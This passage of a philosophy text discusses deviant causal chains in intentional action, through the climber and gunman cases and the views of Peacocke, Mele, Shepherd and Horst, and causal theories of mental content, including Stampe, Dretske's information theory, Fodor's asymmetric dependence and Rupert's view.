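In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between his state of mind and the movement of his hands. Davidson also discusses a case in which it goes wrong later, after a gunman has fired at his victim. The shot misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, whereas the climber did nothing intentional with the rope.

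Deviance before the movement is usually called basic deviance. Deviance can also occur inside the body without being basic. Keil quotes an example from Ralf Stoecker about a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The deviance occurs inside his body, but after he has acted, so his case is the same kind as the gunman's.

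The nephew's case is harder to classify because the answer depends on how we fill in the story. If he chose to drive fast and failed to see who was crossing the road, the deviance came after the movement. If his agitation made his hands jerk the wheel, the fatal swerve was as involuntary as the climber's slip, even though he was driving intentionally.

An obvious way to rule out deviance after the movement is to require events to follow the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer replied to Chisholm that someone who brings about an end intentionally must also bring about the means intentionally, and the nephew didn't intend the collision. Keil objects that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and that plans leave out most details. A gunman who aims at his victim's heart but kills him by hitting a lung has still killed him intentionally. Shaffer's condition therefore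 needs a limit on how far events can stray from the plan, and there is probably no precise one.

Even a perfect account of following a plan would not solve the climber's case, because he could plan to open his hands at that exact moment and nervousness could be what makes them open. Most proposed solutions therefore address basic deviance.

### Tracking the plan

Suppose the climber has 20 metres of rope, and any plan to let some of it out would alarm him equally. We can compare him with a skilled climber who stays calm.

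| Plan | Rope the skilled climber lets out | Rope the unnerved climber lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the man half a metre to a foothold | 0.5 m | 20 m |
| Lower him 2 metres to a ledge | 2 m | 20 m |
| Drop him | 20 m | 20 m |

If both climbers plan to drop the man, their plans cause them to let out the same amount of rope. But if they had planned something else, the skilled climber would have let out however much rope the new plan required, while the unnerved climber would still have let out the same amount.

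In 1979, Christopher Peacocke turned this difference into a condition that he called differential explanation. The content of the attitude has to be a necessary part of the explanation of the behaviour, and the laws behind the explanation have to fix the behaviour as a function of that content. If *x* is the length of rope that the climber plans to let out, and *f*(*x*) is the length he does let out, the two functions are:

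Skilled climber: *f*(*x*) = *x*

Unnerved climber: *f*(*x*) = 20

The second function is constant, so the content of the plan does no work in it.

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, gives a related diagnosis using Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, it pecks at a scarlet target because the target is red, and citing scarlet is too specific. Similarly, the climber's hands went slack because he had an alarming thought, and citing his plan to drop the man is too specific. But a climber with steady nerves might be able to think calmly about anything except dropping his partner. Only that plan would loosen his grip, so citing it is not too specific, yet the slip is still an accident.

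Peacocke's condition has trouble with real but imprecise abilities. Scott Sehon describes a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. If he had aimed for 69 or 71, his arm might have moved at exactly the same speed, yet he moved it intentionally. A defender of the condition could require only a rough match between ranges of intention and ranges of movement. Erasmus Mayr replies with the example of a man who can wiggle his ears but can't control how they wiggle. He can carry out only one intention with his ears, so their movement can hardly vary with what he intends.

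Behaviour can also be a function of a plan for the wrong reason. Suppose that the more rope the climber thinks of letting out, the more his palms sweat, and that, by a coincidence of friction, the rope always slips by exactly the length he had in mind. His behaviour now varies with his plan as closely as the skilled climber's does. It still seems wrong to say that he lowered his partner to the ledge, at least the first time. If it happened every time and he came to rely on it, we might begin to say that he had found an unusual way of letting out rope.

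Peacocke himself saw a different problem in cases where a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain and stimulates his nerves to move his arm. The movement could fit the intention very well, but the neurophysiologist seems to be the one moving the arm. Peacocke therefore excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. This seems too strict, since someone whose nerves no longer work might move his arm with the help of an assistant who faithfully passes on each signal.

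John Bishop (not the Bishop who deleted branches from a robot's program) tried to separate these cases in 1989. He required sensitivity, meaning that if the agent's intention had been different, within a wide enough range, the behaviour would have differed to match. He also required the agent to sustain the movement while it was under way. If feedback about the movement goes to anyone's mind, it must go to the agent's. The action is therefore still the agent's when the assistant only passes on signals, but a neurophysiologist who watches the arm and corrects its course takes over the action, as the owner with the joystick takes over the robot's driving.

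Bishop's proposal explains well why a movement can still be the person's own action when a radio link connects brain and body, but not when a puppeteer controls the body. It is less convincing when the helper is only a safeguard. If the assistant glances at the arm to check that the equipment is working, and never has to correct anything, it is odd that the glance should determine whether the patient raised his own arm.

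### Guidance

Alfred Mele suggests that in normal action, forming an intention to do something now directly starts the signals to the muscles. The climber's intention, if he has one, first makes him nervous, and his nervousness then loosens his grip. Requiring a direct link rules out deviance between the intention and the start of those signals.

But things can go wrong after the signals start. In one of Mele's examples, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. We could imagine that his hand had already started towards the glass in the normal way when the shaking took over, and that the intention kept him upset, and so kept his hand shaking, until the glass fell. The intention would then have sustained the movement without steering it. Mele therefore also requires the intention to guide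 the movement by keeping it on course.

Guidance is hard to define without assuming that nothing deviant is happening. Keil discusses Mele's description of imaginary agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. The climber's problem could not arise for such agents, because nervousness would stop their hands from doing anything. But Mele admits that this is a stipulation and leaves open whether people are built that way. Mele and Paul Moser's full 1994 analysis, quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), uses the word "suitably" five times. For example, the agent must be suitably guided by a plan and have suitably reliable control. A critic can fairly ask whether "suitably" means anything more than "not in a deviant way".

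Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that guidance distinguishes action from mere movement, whatever caused the movement. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. This account fits the climber's case well, because he was in no position to tighten his hands while they were going slack.

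Di Nucci uses Frankfurt's idea against causal theories in general. He argues that examples of deviance bother us because the agent has lost control, which suggests that we already treat control as necessary for action. If so, whether something is an action can't depend only on which beliefs and desires caused it. Di Nucci doesn't deny that actions have causes or that beliefs and desires play some part in agency.

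This is a good objection to the simple causal theory, but a causal theorist can accept that control matters and try to explain it causally. The coasting driver sees the road, has a preference about where the car should go, and would steer if what he saw stopped matching that preference. Without some such preference, it is hard to say what would count as a correction. His readiness to steer also differs from the intervening device in Laertes's brain, because watching the road and finding nothing wrong is part of how he drives.

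### Control across circumstances

Joshua Shepherd thinks that specifying a particular mechanism, such as attention or feedback, is the wrong approach, because any mechanism can go wrong. Shepherd proposes a general account that starts from what the agent actually did. We describe the agent's condition and surroundings in detail, including how tired or anxious they are, and consider a range of circumstances of the same type. The agent's behaviour is then non-deviantly caused if it meets three conditions:

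1. Its success in carrying out the plan is within the normal range for the agent across those circumstances.
2. The causal route it took leads to that degree of success often enough across those circumstances.
3. The plan is among its causes.

Suppose that in 100 situations like the climber's, a horrified climber who had decided to let go would freeze and grip harder in 90 and drop the rope in 10. A calm climber who had made the same decision would let go in 99. The calm route passes Shepherd's second condition, and the nervous route fails it if one success in ten is not often enough. The man who can only wiggle his ears also passes, since he can do it again whenever he likes, unlike someone whose ears twitched once from nerves.

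Shepherd's account, unlike Bishop's, holds the plan fixed. An agent who could carry out one plan very well, but no variation on it, would exercise control on Shepherd's view but not on Bishop's. Shepherd seems right that such an agent could act intentionally.

The account has more difficulty when success is easy. If the climber's grip is so weak that any twitch will release the rope, his nerves will lead to success almost every time. Shepherd replies that the climber may have planned to let go in a particular way, in which case he failed. But the plan may have been no more detailed than "let go". Shepherd discusses an angel balanced on the head of a pin who intends to fall, and whose intentions produce completely random movements. Since every movement will make the angel fall, Shepherd accepts that whatever it does is non-deviantly caused. That conclusion may be acceptable in the angel's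 case, because the angel doesn't care how it falls. It is much harder to accept that the climber let his partner go when his hands merely shook.

An archer might hit a distant target with only 4 per cent of her arrows, by the same process that produces her misses. Shepherd holds that in such cases both the hits and the misses are non-deviantly caused, and that which arrows hit depends on luck. Whether she hits the target intentionally is a separate question. Quillien, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, proposes that people call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it, and are less inclined to do so when the outcome was left to chance. That would explain why nobody says that a lottery winner won intentionally, although she bought the ticket in order to win and it won in the usual way.

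Shepherd's second condition also depends on how we describe the route. If we describe it as "nerves", it leads to a dropped rope only some of the time, but if we describe it as "nerves that make the hands go slack", it does so every time. We faced the same choice when describing the mechanism that made Laertes stab Hamlet. Shepherd asks us to settle it by building a causal model of the situation, as scientists do for other complicated systems. This is reasonable, but two people could build different models of the same climber.

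### Davidson's doubt

Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. He could say that they must do so "in the right way", perhaps through a course of practical reasoning, but he thought any attempt to replace those words with a list of conditions would fail.

Davidson thought that a complete list of the conditions under which beliefs and desires lead to an intentional action would amount to a law, because the action would follow whenever the conditions held. We would then no longer need the word "cause", which he thought we use in such analyses because we lack detailed laws. He had argued independently that no strict laws connect mental states to behaviour, so he concluded that the list could not be completed. He still remained a causal theorist, because something can be a causal power even if nobody can define it.

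Alvin Goldman suggested in 1970 that the right way is whatever process normally leads from wants and beliefs to action, and that philosophers should leave the details to neurophysiology. Keil objects that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only because nobody wants them. A physiologist could fully describe the tremor in the climber's hands without finding a breach of any law of nature, and would need to know what the climber was trying to do before calling the tremor a fault.

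Keil is right that we can't tell from physiology alone which causal chains are deviant. But once we know what a photocopier is for, an engineer can usually explain the difference between a good copy and a page that looks like the original only because ink happened to spill that way. Davidson's argument also applies only to conditions that guarantee an action. Shepherd requires a route to succeed "with sufficient frequency", which gives at most a rough regularity of the kind Davidson allowed. Shepherd's account will therefore be vague about borderline cases, but perhaps our judgements about those cases are vague too.

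Peter Brian Barry describes a debate between causalists, who hold that explaining an action by its goal is also a way of giving its cause, and non-causalists, who deny this. Sehon, a non-causalist, thinks that deviance counts against causalism. If we say only that the climber's hands did not open *in order to* drop the man, we get the right answer without mentioning causes. But non-causalists must then explain what makes this true, and they still have to explain what makes it true that the poisoner, who had two reasons for killing Charles, acted on only one.

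### Why success is no accident

Horst (2015), in *Actions and accidents*, argues that the problem goes beyond the failure of particular solutions. When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that they are doing what they intend to do. Horst thinks there are systematic reasons why the causal theory cannot account for this.

To develop the charge, a critic can argue that the causal theory starts with an intention and a movement, each of which could exist without the other, and adds only that the intention caused the movement. Causes don't generally represent their effects. Ice on a road can cause a skid without being about skidding. So the fact that an intention caused a movement doesn't explain why the movement was the one the intention represented. The theorist can add that intentions of this kind usually cause matching movements, but this only tells us that there are many matches,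 and many matches need explaining as much as one does.

Horst proposes instead that intentions are a special kind of cause, because representing their effects is essential to them. The ice would have caused the same skid whatever it represented, or if it represented nothing. On this view, an intention brings about its effect partly by representing it, so the fit between the two is not accidental. Elizabeth Anscombe had said something similar in 1957 about people's knowledge of their own intentional actions, which she called "the cause of what it understands".

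This describes the skilled climber well. He lets out two metres because that is how much he means to let out, and he can say what he is doing without watching the rope.

The causal theorist's best reply is that ordinary causes can produce a non-accidental match. A locksmith's machine copies a key by running a guide along the original while a blade, fixed to the guide, cuts the blank. The depth of each notch in the copy depends on the depth of the original at the same place. The skilled climber's behaviour depends on the climber's beliefs and desires in a similar way. This dependence explains a single match without appealing to a long record of matches, and it requires no special kind of cause. If the machine jammed and the blade slipped but happened to cut the right shape, the original would have helped to cause a perfect copy by accident. The unnerved climber's beliefs and desires likewise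 cause matching behaviour by accident.

The comparison is incomplete because a key and its copy match in shape, whereas an action matches an intention by being what the intention is about. A causal theorist has to explain both how some state in the climber's brain controls the length of rope and why that state is about two metres of rope. The locksmith's machine helps explain only the control, so the theorist also needs a theory of content.

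Horst's view has two difficulties. First, people often fail to do what they intend. Davidson mentions someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer. That intention represents an effect it never has, so representing its effect can be essential to an intention only when the intention succeeds, or only as something the intention is supposed to do. The second difficulty is the unnerved climber. If he decided to let go, his intention both represented and caused the release of the rope. Horst can say that it didn't cause the release *by* representing it. But "by representing it" then serves the same purpose as Davidson's "in the right way", and a critic can just as easily ask for an analysis of it.

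Horst could answer that acting on an intention needs no analysis, because it is more basic than the intention and the movement taken separately. Horst's view would then be closer to Davidson's than it first appears, since neither would expect to define intentional action in simpler terms. They would still disagree about whether the causation involved is of the ordinary kind. The locksmith's machine gives some reason to side with Davidson, since it shows that ordinary causation can account for at least part of intentional action.

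### One fluke and a reliable agent

The climber may have let out rope exactly as he meant to on thousands of occasions, and one involuntary slip doesn't make him any less of an agent. A system can be an agent even when the way a particular act came about makes that act a fluke, because being an agent depends on a pattern of behaviour.

The kitchen robot could have the same kind of accident. Suppose it sees a spoon beside the bin and starts planning how to pick it up. The planning overheats a faulty chip, the heat makes the robot's arm jerk, and the arm knocks the spoon into the bin. The robot's belief and desire caused behaviour that fit them, but only by luck. On all other mornings, it picks up spoons properly.

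Now suppose that another robot has a loose camera cable that makes contact on about one morning in twenty. On the other nineteen, the robot wanders about and bumps into the cupboards. This morning the cable works, and the robot sees the spoon, drives around a chair and puts the spoon in the bin. It was lucky that the cable worked, but given that it did, the robot didn't reach the spoon by luck, because it would have gone to the window if the spoon had been there.

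| | The act came about properly | The act was a fluke |
|---|---|---|
| Usually reliable | The kitchen robot on an ordinary morning | The kitchen robot whose arm jerks |
| Usually unreliable | The robot with the loose cable, on a good morning | The coin-tossing machine that reaches the spoon |

Both questions are about what would have happened in other circumstances, but the relevant circumstances differ. To judge one act, we vary the plan or the position of the spoon but keep the route that produced the act, including a cable that happens to be working. To judge the system, we also vary whether the cable works. So the robot with the loose cable could fail Pettit's demand for reliability and still have done some things properly this morning.

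The robot with the loose cable might still count as an agent if having a capacity matters more than using it often. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien notes that people who sometimes behave compulsively and repetitively are still agents, and suggests that an agent needs capacities for flexible behaviour even if it doesn't always exercise them. Unlike the coin-tossing machine, which lacks such capacities altogether, the robot has everything it needs except a steady connection, like a patient who is lucid for an hour a week.

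The two questions aren't completely independent, though. A few of an agent's acts can be flukes, but probably not all of them. Suppose a creature's supposed desires were only ever satisfied because they made it tremble and the trembling happened to bring about what it wanted. A functionalist would have little reason to call those states desires, since nothing in the creature would tend to bring about what it wanted in light of what it believed. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight counts as a desire because it could also have led him to lower his partner to a ledge if he had been calmer.

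## Causal and counterfactual theories of mental content

The counterfactual test can vary the kitchen robot's belief about the spoon only if the robot has a state that is about the spoon. Something must determine that state's content, just as something must make the climber's plan a plan about rope.

An accidental correlation between an internal state and something in the world isn't enough to make the state about that thing. Suppose that charge pattern A has occurred in the robot's chip on forty mornings, each time with a spoon beside the stove and a waltz playing on a neighbour's radio. The radio has no effect on the chip, and the pattern would have occurred without the waltz, so we wouldn't conclude that the robot believes a waltz is playing.

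Causal theories of content begin with this difference. Roughly, they hold that a state is about whatever causes it. Their defenders want to explain content without assuming any, so they try to use only terms such as "cause", "law" and "probability", and to avoid "means", "refers to" and "true". The theories must also allow for misrepresentation, in which a state's content is false of the situation that caused it. When a mirror fools the kitchen robot, we explain its trip to an empty patch of floor by saying that it has a false belief, and we would lose that explanation if inner states could never be false.

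### Stampe's fidelity conditions

Dennis Stampe started the modern discussion in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he argued against the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents, as a picture does. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as closely, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

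The photographer's finger on the button also helped to cause the photograph, so a causal theorist has to say which causes matter. Stampe proposed that a state represents what would cause it under "fidelity conditions", in which nothing disturbs the process that usually produces it. One of his examples is a tree, which adds one ring a year in ordinary weather. If it failed to grow during a drought, it might have only twelve rings after thirteen years. The rings would then misrepresent the tree's age as twelve, because twelve years of growth would have produced them in ordinary weather. Similarly, charge pattern A would be about a spoon beside the stove if that is what would cause it when the lens is clean and nobody has set up a mirror.

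In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) asks why the passing years count as the cause of a tree's rings and ordinary weather only as a background condition. He compares the tree with a coin in his pocket. The coin's width varies with air temperature if his body temperature is fixed, and with his body temperature if air temperature is fixed. There seems to be no reason to say that the coin represents one temperature and that the other is merely a condition for representing it accurately. We know what a thermometer represents because people made it to measure air temperature. But a maker's purpose already has content, so this helps a causal theorist only if there are also purposes that nobody had in mind, such as those that natural selection might give to an organ.

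Even if we agreed on the right conditions, we would still need to know what a state means when they don't hold. Suppose that in good light only horses cause a certain state, and in bad light both horses and cows do. If we say that the state means "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light, it is never false. The online survey *Causal Theories of Mental Content* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same name) makes a similar point about the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats molecules as points. Physicists stop applying the law when the pressure is so high that the size of the molecules matters. But someone who uses ideal conditions to explain misrepresentation has to apply the content from good light in bad light, where the idealisation fails.

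Fodor acknowledged in 1984 that a causal theory of this kind would make beliefs formed in normal conditions true by definition, and he accepted that consequence. The survey describes a visual illusion that makes the consequence seem hard to accept. Two halves of a figure contain exactly the same purple, but one half looks much darker because the eye pools signals from neighbouring cells. This pooling usually makes vision more accurate, so nothing has malfunctioned, and the viewer can be in good light and close to the page. We could still call the conditions abnormal, but apparently only because we already know that people see the wrong colour in them.

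### Information and chance

In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. His definition, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats, is that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if:

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

The vertical bar means "given", and *k* stands for what the receiver already knows. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if this is certain given the reading but not certain without it.

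Dretske illustrates *k* with a peanut hidden under one of four shells. Two investigators both see that shell 3 is empty, but only one has already looked under shells 1 and 2 and found nothing.

| | Chance of shell 4 before seeing shell 3 | Chance of shell 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty | 1/2 | 1 |
| Has not looked under them | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The same empty shell therefore carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 for one investigator but not for the other.

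The probabilities in the definition have to come from lawful connections. Suppose that whenever one person happens to dial a friend's number, a stranger across town happens to dial somebody else's. The second telephone's ringing carries no information about the first call, however often the coincidence has occurred. Similarly, Dretske says that even if tea leaves correctly described someone's future, they would carry no information about it unless their arrangement depended on what the person was going to do. He also imagines two rooms that are both at 72 degrees. The thermometer in his own room carries information only about that room, because it would have read something else if his room had been at a different temperature, whatever the temperature in the other room.

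This restriction makes information a little more like belief. If all the round toys in a playroom are plastic by accident, a state can depend on a toy's being round without depending on its being plastic. Such a state carries the information that the toy is round but not that it is plastic, just as a child can believe the first without believing the second.

Dretske has several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (also 0.91), but not that it is both, since the probability of both would be only about 0.83 if colour and size were independent. He also accepts what he calls the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a lower threshold, information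 could be lost between one signal and the next. A chain of ten links, each 91 per cent reliable, might be only 39 per cent reliable from end to end. A further reason is that nobody knows that a ball is red just because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

Hardly anything seems to meet this standard, since the spring in a voltmeter might weaken or a prankster might be moving the needle. Dretske replies that we always measure information against a background of stable conditions, and treat departures from that background as having no chance of happening. Similarly, we call a fridge empty although it is full of air. He admits that what we take for granted is somewhat arbitrary.

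He also describes when information, rather than the event that carries it, causes a belief. A friend has arranged to announce himself by three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe he has arrived, the information that he has arrived causes your belief. The knocks might also frighten a fly, but any knocks of the same loudness would have done that, so the information didn't frighten it. Like the glass that the soprano broke, the fly reacts to the sound and not to what the sound indicates.

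Information in Dretske's sense is always true. He says false information is no more a kind of information than "a decoy duck is a kind of duck". Beliefs can be false, so a belief must be more than a state that carries information.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose a girl has a brain state, H, that we would like to call the thought that there is a horse. Horses cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of H, and cows seen at dusk cause the other 5.

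| Possible content of H | Probability, given H | Is H true when a cow causes it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a horse | 0.95 | No |
| There is a cow | 0.05 | Yes |
| There is a horse or a cow | 1 | Yes |

By Dretske's definition, H carries the information that there is a horse or a cow, but not that there is a horse. If H means whatever information it carries, then the girl who looks across a field at dusk and seems to mistake a cow for a horse has made no mistake, because she thinks that there is a horse or a cow, and there is. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "this or that".

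Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would let H carry the information that there is a horse, but H would still carry the information that there is a horse or a cow, and it correlates more reliably with that condition. We could also treat dusk as a departure from the background conditions, like a broken spring. The probability of a horse would then be 1, but we would again face Stampe's problem of explaining why dusk doesn't count.

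We can remove any error in the same way, by adding whatever caused the state to the list of things the state is about. We can thus make any inner state count as true by inventing a content for it, just as an interpreter could make any behaviour look reasonable by inventing beliefs and desires to match.

For the kitchen robot, charge pattern A would mean there is either a spoon in a certain place or a reflection that looks like one. The robot's belief would then be true when it drives to the reflection, but its behaviour would be harder to understand. If it wanted a clear floor and believed only that it was looking at a spoon or a reflection, we might expect it to check before closing its gripper. Instead, it behaves as if it simply believed there was a spoon.

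The problem can also arise without error. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" will probably think of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought isn't about the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, the person doesn't believe anything false.

### Learning what a horse is

Dretske tries to solve the problem by separating the time when someone learns a concept from the time when they use it. He compares a concept to the blue ink on a map. Blue means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and a careless map-maker can still put blue where there is no water. Dretske thinks that learning can give a pattern of neurons a similar job, even though nobody assigns it. A parent shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until a state in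 the child's head occurs consistently in response to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state occurs, but it is false.

Suppose the girl's teacher shows her only horses, always close up and in good light, and H occurs 60 times during the lessons. A horse causes H each time, so the probability of a horse, given H, is 1 during the lessons. When a cow causes H a year later, H still means that there is a horse, so the girl is wrong.

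Dretske uses training to narrow down content as well. Water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample that carries the information that it is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. To find out which piece of information a child has learned to respond to, he suggests testing the child with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust or air. This is a counterfactual test of a single concept rather than a whole agent.

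Fodor objects that there is no moment at which learning stops and use begins, and that the proposal leaves no way for innate beliefs to be false. His main objection is that the proposal doesn't solve the problem even for a girl whose lessons ended on a definite day. If her teacher had shown her a cow at dusk during the lessons, it would have caused H then too, since her eyesight didn't change when the lessons ended. If we include what would have happened during training, her training connected H to horses or cows at dusk, so the cow she sees a year later makes H true.

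Dretske can't easily reply that only the actual lessons determine what a concept covers. Fodor points out that Dretske himself considered someone who lives on a planet with both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water, and who learns the word "water" from samples of only one of them. Dretske held that this person's concept still covers both liquids.

Dretske could say that the teacher would have corrected the girl for calling a cow a horse. But then H means "horse" because of what the teacher wanted her to learn, and the content of the teacher's wants also needs explaining. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, also concludes that learning doesn't give Dretske the possibility of misrepresentation he needs. A child might instead learn without a teacher, by finding that she can't ride a cow. That seems more promising, but it makes content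 depend on what happens when the child acts, as well as on what causes her states.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. The girl's state H occurs when she sees a cow at dusk because the cow looks like a horse and horses cause H. So it seems that cows can cause H only because horses can, whereas horses would cause H even if cows didn't. Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor* illustrate this one-way dependence with paging someone in a hotel. Nobody can page you by name unless you have a name, but you can have one without being paged.

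In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, H means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything other than a horse causes H, its power to do so depends on the power of horses to cause H, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that if horses stopped causing H, the other things would stop at that same moment.

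We can apply these conditions by breaking one connection at a time.

| Change | Do horses cause H? | Do cows at dusk cause H? |
|---|---|---|
| Horses lose their power to cause H | No | No |
| The girl gets glasses and stops confusing the animals | Yes | No |

If both rows are right, H means "horse", and it is false when a cow causes it. The proportions no longer matter. On a dairy farm, cows at dusk might cause H 95 times in 100, and it would still mean "horse" as long as cows' power to cause H depended on horses' power to cause it.

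Fodor's theory also has to exclude the content "horse or cow". According to the encyclopedia, the theory does this because the law that horses or cows cause H depends on the law that horses cause H. If horses couldn't cause H, neither could cows, so the wider law would fail too. But if the wider law failed, horses alone might still cause H. According to the encyclopedia's notes, the matter isn't quite so simple, and Fodor explained it differently in 1987 and in 1990.

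The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food made it salivate earlier, but salivating doesn't mean "food". This dependence runs through the dog's past training, so if food suddenly stopped making the dog salivate, the bell might still do so for a while.

### Objections to asymmetric dependence

H is an event in the brain, and it isn't obvious why cows can set it off only because horses can. An easy explanation is that H means "horse" and the girl mistakes the cow for one, but this uses the meaning of H to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain it. The encyclopedia cites several critics who made this charge of circularity in the 1990s.

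A defender could look for a physical explanation instead. Perhaps part of the girl's visual system responds to an outline that all horses have and cows seem to have in poor light. If that part failed, neither animal would cause H, and we could say so without mentioning what H means.

But horses could also lose their power to cause H because their appearance changed. If breeders gave all horses humps and the girl's visual system stayed the same, horses would stop causing H, but cows at dusk would still cause it, since their outline would be the same. The cows' power would then not depend on the horses'. So Fodor needs a reason to consider the case where her visual system is broken and ignore the case where horses have humps, and that reason can't be that H is about horses.

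The example of the humps also raises a problem about causes nearer to H than the horse. A horse causes H through light, a pattern on the retina and signals in the optic nerve. Suppose for simplicity that every horse produces the same retinal pattern. If that pattern lost its power to cause H, horses would lose theirs too. But if horses changed shape, the pattern could still cause H. The horses' power therefore depends on the pattern's, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's conditions H means the pattern on the retina.

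The theory handles more distant causes much better. A farmer who lets horses into the field causes H, but only because horses cause H, so H isn't about the farmer. But the same reasoning always favours the cause closest to the brain.

In reality, horses produce countless patterns, and they also make sounds. If one pattern stopped causing H, horses would still cause it through the others. Fodor thought that such considerations protected his theory, but *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa 1997) challenges the two reasons he gave. If each pattern can cause H independently of the rest, there may be no single law that all the others depend on, so Fodor's conditions would give H no content.

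Asymmetric dependence seems to favour the view that the kitchen robot's states are about dark patches in its camera image rather than spoons. The robot would then be an agent that manages its own camera image, and spoons would be relevant to its goals only because they cause the patches.

Other cases cause trouble for Fodor's second condition. In 1994, Adams and Aizawa argued that a drug, or an electrode in the right place, could set off almost any brain state whether or not horses could. The electrode's power wouldn't depend on the horses', so H would fail the condition and would not mean "horse" by this theory, even if nobody ever used such an electrode on the girl. (Fodor could stress that he asks only about things that actually cause H, but even one real electrode would then be enough to cause the problem.)

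They also discuss jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. If jadeite had lost its power to cause thoughts of jade, nephrite would have lost it too, and vice versa. Because this dependence is mutual, the thought can't be about jadeite alone or nephrite alone. It can't be about jade in general either, because the law linking jade to the thought would fail if the law for either mineral did.

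### How good a cause is

In 1999, Robert Rupert suggested a simpler way to decide whether H means "horse" or "cow". He in effect reversed Dretske's question, asking how likely H is given a horse, rather than how likely a horse is given H. Suppose the girl has seen 100 horses, which caused H 95 times, and 500 cows, which caused H 5 times. For Rupert, a state means the natural kind, such as an animal species or a chemical substance, whose members cause it most efficiently. Horses cause H on 95 per cent of occasions and cows on only 1 per cent, so H means "horse".

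Rupert counts only what has actually happened to a person, so electrodes that nobody has used don't matter. His restriction to natural kinds excludes "horse or cow at dusk" and probably patterns on the retina. But the encyclopedia gives the example of a child who has rarely seen a pig and doesn't always recognise one, but thinks of pigs whenever somebody asks what animal goes "oink, oink". If such questions count as a natural kind, Rupert's theory would imply that the child's thought is about the question rather than pigs.

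The restriction also makes Rupert's theory much less useful for the kitchen robot, because spoons aren't a natural kind. And since he considers only actual encounters, a coincidence in a short life could give a state the wrong content. A child who has met only one donkey, which happened to look like a horse that day, might have thought H every time they met a donkey.

### Counterfactuals in place of probabilities

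In 2006, Cohen and Meskin (not the Cohen who discusses Laertes) kept the idea of information but defined it without probabilities. *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* quotes their definition, which comes to this:

*x*'s being *F* carries information about *y*'s being *G* if and only if the counterfactual "if *y* had not been *G*, *x* would not have been *F*" is non-vacuously true.

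Both events must actually have happened. The word "non-vacuously" is there because philosophers usually count a counterfactual as true if its first part is impossible. Without it, every event would carry the information that two and two make four.

On a sunny morning, a horse causes H in the girl. If the horse had not been there, the field would have been empty, so H would not have occurred. H therefore carries the information that there is a horse, even though a cow at dusk would also have caused H. Dretske could agree only by ruling out the cow as a relevant possibility. Accidental correlations carry no information on this definition either. For example, the charge pattern in the robot would still have occurred if the neighbour's radio had been silent.

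One of several advantages Cohen and Meskin see in their theory over Dretske's is that they don't have to say what his probabilities are. Dretske's own measles example counts against treating them as frequencies. Suppose that all of Herman's children have measles by coincidence. The frequency of measles among them is 100 per cent, but Dretske denies that being Herman's child carries the information that a child has measles. If probabilities were tendencies of causes to produce effects, the probability of a fire given smoke would be the smoke's tendency to produce the fire, but smoke doesn't produce the fire it comes from. If they were degrees of belief, information would depend on somebody's opinions. Loewer had already raised the problem of interpreting Dretske's probabilities in 1983.

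Cohen and Meskin's definition also leaves out what the receiver knows, which Dretske's includes as *k*. Knowledge has content, so using it to explain content looks circular. Dretske thought he could avoid this by applying his definition again to explain how the receiver came to know each thing, a step Cohen and Meskin don't need.

Their definition has trouble with idle devices, as the counterfactual test did. Suppose a thermometer reads 70 degrees because the room is at 70, but an angel would have moved it to 70 if the room had been colder. The reading then carries no information about the room's temperature, although the angel did nothing. Cohen and Meskin note that it might still carry the information that either the room is at 70 degrees or an angel moved the thermometer. Dretske's theory gives a similar result, because a reading of 70 no longer guarantees that the room is at 70. Both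 theories can accept this because neither defines information as a kind of causation, but it means we can't determine what actually controlled an agent's behaviour from information alone.

### Chains and shells

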